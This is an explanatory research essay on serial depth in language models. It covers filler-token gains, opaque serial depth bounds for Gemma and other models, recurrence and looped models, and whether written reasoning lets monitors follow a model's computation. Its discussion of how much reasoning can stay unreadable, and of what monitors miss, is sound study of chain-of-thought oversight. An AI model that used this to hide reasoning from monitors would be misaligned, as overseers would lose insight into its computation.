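
Greenblatt's figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that put the numbers from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer as filler. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that two older models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler than without it. More recent models can gain a great deal from filler, as the table shows (again in percent).

| Task | Model | Without filler | With filler |
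|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 |
| Two hops | Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 |
| Three hops | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 | 34 |
| Last letter of a name the model must look up | DeepSeek V3 | 61 | 70 |
| Chained equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31 | 61 |
| Chained equations | Kimi K2 | 18 | 36 |
| Sum of two recalled numbers | DeepSeek V3 | 21 | 24 |

The last four rows are from Brauer and colleagues. A simple version of the equation task is to find $3y - 79$ when $x = 51$ and $y = 2x - 21$. The model has to work out that $y$ is 81 before it can reach the answer, 164.

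Filler, like the padding tokens in the theory, adds room for parallel work but no serial steps. Brauer and colleagues' observations fit this. Without filler, the intermediate values of the equations appeared one after another in successive layers at the answer position, and adding filler spread them over many positions but kept their order through the layers. When the model wrote its steps out, each value appeared just before the token for that value.

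Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model used these values by replacing its stored keys and values at the filler positions with those from a similar question. On questions that required adding a recalled fact to a given number, the other question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and it came first in 13% of cases.

Filler didn't help when it came before the question, when the model had nothing to work on yet. Repeating the question several times raised accuracy about as much as adding filler after the question did.

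Greenblatt had earlier found that both methods help with mathematics. On fairly easy competition problems, filler raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%. Accuracy was also 51% when the prompt described the filler numbers as distractors, which suggests that the gain did not depend on telling the model it had extra space to think. With each problem repeated five times, the model solved about half the problems that it estimated would take a typical strong high-school contestant three to four minutes.

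Some effects of filler don't come from extra computation, and some filler seems to change how the model interprets its task. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested Qwen3-235B and found that every type of filler helped on a counting task but none helped on arithmetic, where accuracy stayed near zero. On multiplication, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5%, while lists of animals or fruits reduced it almost to zero.

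### Better answers at the same depth

Developers rarely publish the number of layers in their leading models, so added depth could account for part of the progress since GPT-4. But accuracy also varies widely within a single model, where the number of layers is fixed. Opus 4 answered 17% of two-hop questions correctly without filler and 31% with it. On a set of questions about better-known facts, it answered 52% correctly with filler.

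Better storage of facts is one likely reason. A model that retrieves the intermediate answer confidently has a cleaner input for the next lookup, and a fact available in several layers can be used for either lookup. Greenblatt suspects, with low confidence, that Gemini 3 Pro did well partly because it knows award winners unusually well. On a set of questions that used better-known facts and left out the awards, its accuracy fell from 60% to 53%, while Opus 4's improved.

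The first hop can also finish sooner. This could matter a lot, since in Biran and colleagues' experiment, moving a vector to an earlier layer was often enough to correct the answer. A model that has learned to find Tesla's age in 20 layers instead of 40 has 20 more layers to find radon.

Other questions need fewer steps in sequence than they seem to. In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would continue to have trouble combining facts without written steps. One test question was to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which Euler died. A model can recall 92 and 76 at the same time and then add them. By the end of 2025, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered the question correctly in all 128 attempts.

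A harder question was which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. After the addition gives 82, the model has to do another lookup to get lead. Gemini 3 Pro was right 80% of the time with filler, while Opus 4.5 failed every time. On larger sets of such questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 89% when it had to give the sum and 36% when it had to name the element. Opus 4.5 fell from 86% to 7%. The element questions used a slightly different mix of facts, but the size of the drop suggests that the extra lookup caused most of it.

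Even so, a shortage of layers can't fully explain failures on long chains. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables of all the relevant facts, so it only had to match text at each hop. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model answered every two- and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Its layers can therefore carry out four lookups in a row when the facts are in the prompt, but not when it has to recall them from its weights.

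## Can serial depth predict what a model can reason through?

Serial depth can help rule out long computations in a single forward pass, but it poorly predicts what a model will learn to do. Researchers can now calculate an upper bound on a particular language model's serial depth, mainly to judge how much of its reasoning has to pass through readable text.

### The longest unreadable computation

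Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth over all the computation a model does to answer a prompt. If a model writes 500 tokens, they treat the process as one large circuit made of 500 copies of the network, with each copy's output connected to the inputs of all later copies. They then mark the points in this circuit that people can interpret. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation between marked points.

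In an ordinary language model, every token counts as a readable point, so each unreadable computation ends after one forward pass. Writing more tokens therefore barely changes the serial depth of the model's unreadable computation.

Strictly, the definition uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same function and has a size polynomial in the number of parameters. Without this size limit, a giant lookup table could replace any network. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is probably intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound from the longest path through the network's own operations. An operation on one or two numbers adds one level, and a sum of $n$ numbers adds $\log_2 n$ levels, rounded up.

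In Gemma 3 1B, each vector has 1,152 entries, so multiplying it by a matrix takes 1 + 11 = 12 levels. In 22 of the model's 26 layers, attention covers only the last 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. The other four layers attend to the whole text, and each has a depth of 181 at the maximum length. Reading the input and producing the output add 48 levels, for a total of 4,490.

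| Model | Layers | Bound calculated by hand | Bound from the automatic calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Text length matters even less. Doubling it adds 8 levels to the bound for the 1B model and 20 for the 27B model.

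The automatic calculator works from a model's code and takes a few seconds, whereas a careful calculation by hand can take hours. Its bounds are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand because it misses simplifications, such as folding a final addition into the sum before it.

### Dense models and mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative feed-forward sublayers, called experts, in each layer and sends each token through only a few of them. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a serial depth bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active for each token. The bound for the dense Gemma 3 12B was 11,268, and they concluded that experts probably reduce depth.

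The comparison is weak evidence for this, because the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and a text of 512 tokens, while Gemma had 48 layers and a text of about 128,000 tokens. The number of layers matters much more than the length of the text. By the hand-calculated formula, a 512-token text would lower Gemma's bound only from 8,754 to 8,626. The result shows that a designer can keep a large model shallow by adding parameters as experts instead of as layers, but not that experts make a model shallower when the number of layers stays the same.

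In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) later used the same calculator and got the opposite ranking. Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, scored 21,235, and the dense Gemma 4 31B scored 13,750. They explain that the program sorts tokens by expert to process them in batches, then restores the original order. The calculator counts this sorting, although it doesn't affect the model's output and a shallower circuit could leave it out. An upper bound can therefore be high because of how someone wrote the program.

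### What counts as interpretable

The choice of marked points can change the result far more than these details. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether someone who sees only the marked information can answer questions about the model's reasoning, and looking at what training optimized that information for. Ordinary chains of thought do well on both checks because models first learn to write by imitating people, though much heavier reinforcement learning could weaken this argument.

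DiffusionGemma's bound depends heavily on this choice. The model writes a block of 256 tokens by revising the whole block up to 48 times, and each revision passes the current tokens and a vector for each position to the next. If the vectors count as unreadable, the bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If they count as readable, it is 23,571, or 1.1 times. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would reduce the larger bound to about a third.

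Engels and colleagues tested whether the vectors carry hidden information by reducing each one to its eight most probable tokens. The model did just as well on tests of mathematics, science and programming. Performance also held up when they kept only tokens with a probability above 3%, and most of these tokens were guesses at the final text at or near that position. This is fairly good evidence that the vectors are readable in this model, but those in a model with different training might not be.

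Sheffield and colleagues, whose definition comes from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, would still count DiffusionGemma as deep. Under their definition, an intermediate output is a marked point only if it meets several conditions:

- The model first learned to produce it by imitating text or other media that people understand.
- The set of possible outputs hasn't grown since then.
- Nobody has modified the model to use the outputs as a code for some other kind of data.
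- Training doesn't send gradients back through the outputs as if they were continuous vectors.

The two definitions give the same results for ordinary language models but different results for some newer designs. For example, a model can feed back a weighted mixture of several candidate tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count such mixtures as interpretable, but Sheffield and colleagues don't, because the mixtures weren't part of the model's pretraining. Under Sheffield and colleagues' definition, depth therefore grows with every step.

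A developer can apply Sheffield and colleagues' definition before training, knowing only the architecture, the training plan and how people will use the model. But the definition doesn't take into account the text the model actually produces, so the model's depth stays the same even if its chain of thought becomes garbled during reinforcement learning. Sheffield and colleagues considered directly measuring what models can do without written steps, but there is no standard way to draw out a model's best performance, and the measurement can only be made after training.

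### Three bounds for one model

Sheffield and colleagues also allow more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and limit the circuit to $10^{26}$ gates. In September 2026, Redwood Research published a worked example giving Gemma 3 1B a serial depth of 1,954, less than half the other hand-calculated figure. Its circuit packs two 16-bit numbers into one input, merges consecutive operations into one gate and computes normalization alongside other steps. The difference comes from the method, not the model, so figures for different models are comparable only if they are calculated the same way.

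For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of length $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, they give the approximation

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17).$$

With $d = 8{,}192$ and $S = 131{,}072$, each layer adds 86 levels. Doubling the width raises this to 90, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total number of levels. In open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. Redwood Research estimates that if training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, depth will grow by about 22% a year.

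Redwood Research acknowledges that the definition is also flawed because it fully counts computations that couldn't carry out any serious reasoning. For example, each of the 61 layers in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, runs two repetitive normalization procedures with a depth of 100 each. Together they add 12,200 levels, although each procedure works on only 16 numbers and has no learned weights.

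### Depth that grows with the text

With recurrence, the longest unreadable computation can grow with the length of the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated how depth grows in several designs, in terms of the number of tokens ($T$), the vector length ($D$) and the number of reasoning steps ($C$).

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows with |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
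| Recurrent blocks instead of attention | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Chain of thought made of unreadable vectors | $C\,L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Text diffusion with readable intermediate tokens | One forward pass |
| Unreadable memory that lasts between queries | No limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

With 32 layers and 10,000 tokens, a path through recurrent blocks can have about 10,032 steps instead of 32.

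Some recurrent models are much shallower than this. Mamba and DeltaNet models usually process tokens one at a time, but a circuit can combine their updates in parallel, much as it can merge the tables for neighbouring swaps in the cup game. Sheffield and colleagues therefore assign these models a depth only moderately greater than a transformer's.

Looping multiplies depth by the number of loops, but that number normally limits the whole computation too. A new token in its fifth loop reads the keys and values that earlier tokens stored in their fifth loop. Information from a later loop can reach an earlier one only through a written token.

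Some ways of saving memory break this rule. Geiping and colleagues reuse a fixed number of storage slots. With 16 slots, the 17th loop overwrites the first loop's entries. When the next token begins its first loop, it reads what earlier tokens computed in their 17th, so the chain can grow by 16 loops with every token. Each loop of their model has four layers, so 1,000 tokens could allow a chain of about 64,000 layers, compared with 132 in one forward pass. The written tokens would not need to contain any of the intermediate results. Sheffield and colleagues conclude that depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens with this kind of sharing.

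Geiping and colleagues also tried starting each token's loops from the final state of the previous token. This saved one or two loops on average, and it too lets information from late loops reach the early loops of the next token.

Sharing cache entries across loops can save memory with little loss in performance. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026), reusing the final loop's entries raised perplexity by at most 0.85% with five loops and 0.11% with 16 or 32. *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache* (2026) reports that such sharing ruins models trained with a fixed number of loops, but does no harm if training with random loop counts has made the state converge.

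These results also suggest that the extra depth may go largely unused. If the state has settled, the final loop's entries differ little from those of the loops just before it, so swapping them changes little. A model trained to exploit the path might use it much more.

Gizmodo reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called reports about GPT-6 Astra's use of recurrent depth "confused" but did not deny them. According to Redwood Research, he also said that the depth of Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. It is unclear from this statement whether he meant the depth for one token or for a whole text. If he meant one token, the statement would not rule out long unreadable chains across tokens.

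### What a bound can rule out

An upper bound on a model's serial depth rules out a task only if the task needs more depth than the bound allows. For most tasks, nobody can prove how much depth they need. Counting the steps in the obvious method doesn't prove it, because another method may need less depth. For example, applying a thousand swaps one at a time takes a thousand steps, but merging them in pairs takes ten rounds.

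The bounds also count elementary operations, and one lookup takes dozens of them. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, but its bound of 11,662 operations is too high to rule out a chain of 100 lookups. Serial depth is much better for comparing two architectures than for predicting how many facts a model can chain.

Even if a task fits within a model's depth, the model may not learn to do it in training. The table compares predictions based on depth with experimental results.

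| Kind of prediction | Prediction | Outcome | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossibility at fixed depth | Six layers can't track five objects through any number of updates, unless TC0 equals NC1 | The trend in Merrill and Sabharwal's six-layer models reached only about 30 tokens at the greatest width | Yes, but the models failed earlier than the theory requires |
| Minimum depth for successful training | Each added layer allows one more alternating block of letters | The trained models in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* closely followed this | Yes |
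| Minimum depth for successful training | Doubling should reach eight hops with only a few layers | With Sesodia and colleagues' main settings, no model with eight or fewer layers succeeded, counting repetitions | No, training needed more |
| Success with sufficient depth | Two layers can connect the ends of a ten-node chain | Ye and colleagues' models nearly always failed after training on random graphs | No |
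| Success with sufficient depth | Eight layers are more than enough to search 50 nodes | Almost none of Saparov and colleagues' runs succeeded at this size | No |
| Extrapolation by looping | Extra loops should solve longer problems | Kohli and colleagues' models trained on 12 hops reached 19, but too many loops made answers worse | Only within limits |

Predictions of failure were more accurate than predictions of success, as Altabaa and colleagues also found when they compared seven theories. But Merrill and Sabharwal's six-layer models failed at lengths that six layers might be able to handle, so the impossibility result can't fully explain the length at which they began to fail.

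Sesodia and colleagues' models give the clearest evidence that models of equal depth can differ in ability. At a total depth of 16 layers, a four-layer block applied four times and a two-layer block applied eight times each learned the task in two of five runs. An eight-layer block applied twice and an ordinary 16-layer model never learned it. At a total depth of 32, blocks of two and eight layers did about as well as the four-layer block, succeeding in at least four of five runs.

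These results are all for one learning rate, and ordinary models did better at a lower one. Models seem to need a minimum depth, and above that minimum, performance depends on how the layers are shared and trained.

The value of extra loops also depends on training. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, models trained with loop counts drawn from a fixed distribution improved when the number of loops rose from 5 to 16. When training also adjusted the distribution, going beyond five loops made the largest model worse at predicting text but better at school maths problems.

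Results from large language models are another reason to be cautious about using serial depth to predict what a model can reason through. Claude Opus 4 answered almost twice as many two-hop questions correctly when the prompt included filler, even though filler adds no serial steps.

### What else a prediction needs

A prediction should start with the training data. Ye and colleagues could predict which training graphs would lead their model to learn the algorithm because they knew the exact limit on the model's reach. They note that a looser result, such as reach growing exponentially with depth, would not have led to such clear predictions.

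A prediction must also account for whether training rewards partial solutions, which it did not on Abbe and colleagues' cycle task. A useful check before training is to calculate how much the loss falls when a model gets half the procedure right.

What a model learns also depends on the shortcuts available, such as looking up one edge at a time on path-star graphs or counting neighbours on random graphs. To predict what it will learn, researchers would therefore have to know which shortcuts work on the training data and how often they give the wrong answer.

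C-RASP, the small programming language based on counting, predicts better than circuit depth whether a transformer will stay accurate on inputs longer than those it was trained on. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* trained transformers on strings of up to 200 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high for languages that C-RASP can express and fell with length for those it can't. The results were similar across different starting weights.

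*Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) makes a similar point about a version of C-RASP that can also use positions. All the tasks it discusses are in TC0, so a transformer can in principle express them, but models generalize well on some and badly on others. C-RASP explains much of this difference, including why copying is harder when the text contains repetitions.

C-RASP's predictions of eventual success may be true but irrelevant to any feasible training run, because the theory doesn't specify how long the training strings must be. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account its authors know, but points out that it can define a restricted version of parity for every number $k$. The theory therefore predicts that transformers will generalize on all of these versions if the training strings are long enough. No algorithm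 can calculate a sufficient length for every C-RASP program.

No existing measure combines all these factors. Ye and colleagues come closest, but only for a single task and a simplified transformer.

### Beyond one forward pass

A system that writes down its intermediate results can carry out more sequential steps than a single forward pass allows. Redwood Research found no open model with an ordinary chain of thought whose opaque depth exceeds 17,000. If a model with that depth writes 10,000 tokens, the whole computation can have up to 170 million levels in sequence, though its opaque depth is still 17,000.

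OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and has helped to solve long-standing open problems. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra has at most twice GPT-4's depth. A prediction of AI's limits in mathematics based on GPT-4's depth would have been badly wrong. OpenAI doesn't separate the effects of written reasoning and better training, so we can't tell from this example how much the extra serial steps helped.

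The limit on serial computation in one forward pass also makes written reasoning useful to people who want to understand a model. If a problem needs a longer serial computation than one pass allows, the model has to write out some intermediate results to solve it. This argument is strongest for problems with long chains of dependent steps and much weaker for problems a model can solve in parallel or from memory.

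Readable intermediate results may also fail to explain a model's reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model whose text changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7", where a reader can see that the answer changed but not why.

Greater depth also doesn't necessarily make a model harder to understand. Engels and colleagues tested whether a monitor could infer things from a model's written output, such as whether the prompt had contained a hint. DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4 on these tests, even though it is 28.6 times deeper if its vectors count as unreadable. However, most of its answers filled several 256-token blocks, and the model passes only ordinary text from one block to the next. The tests therefore can't show how much a monitor would miss if the model did all its reasoning within one block.
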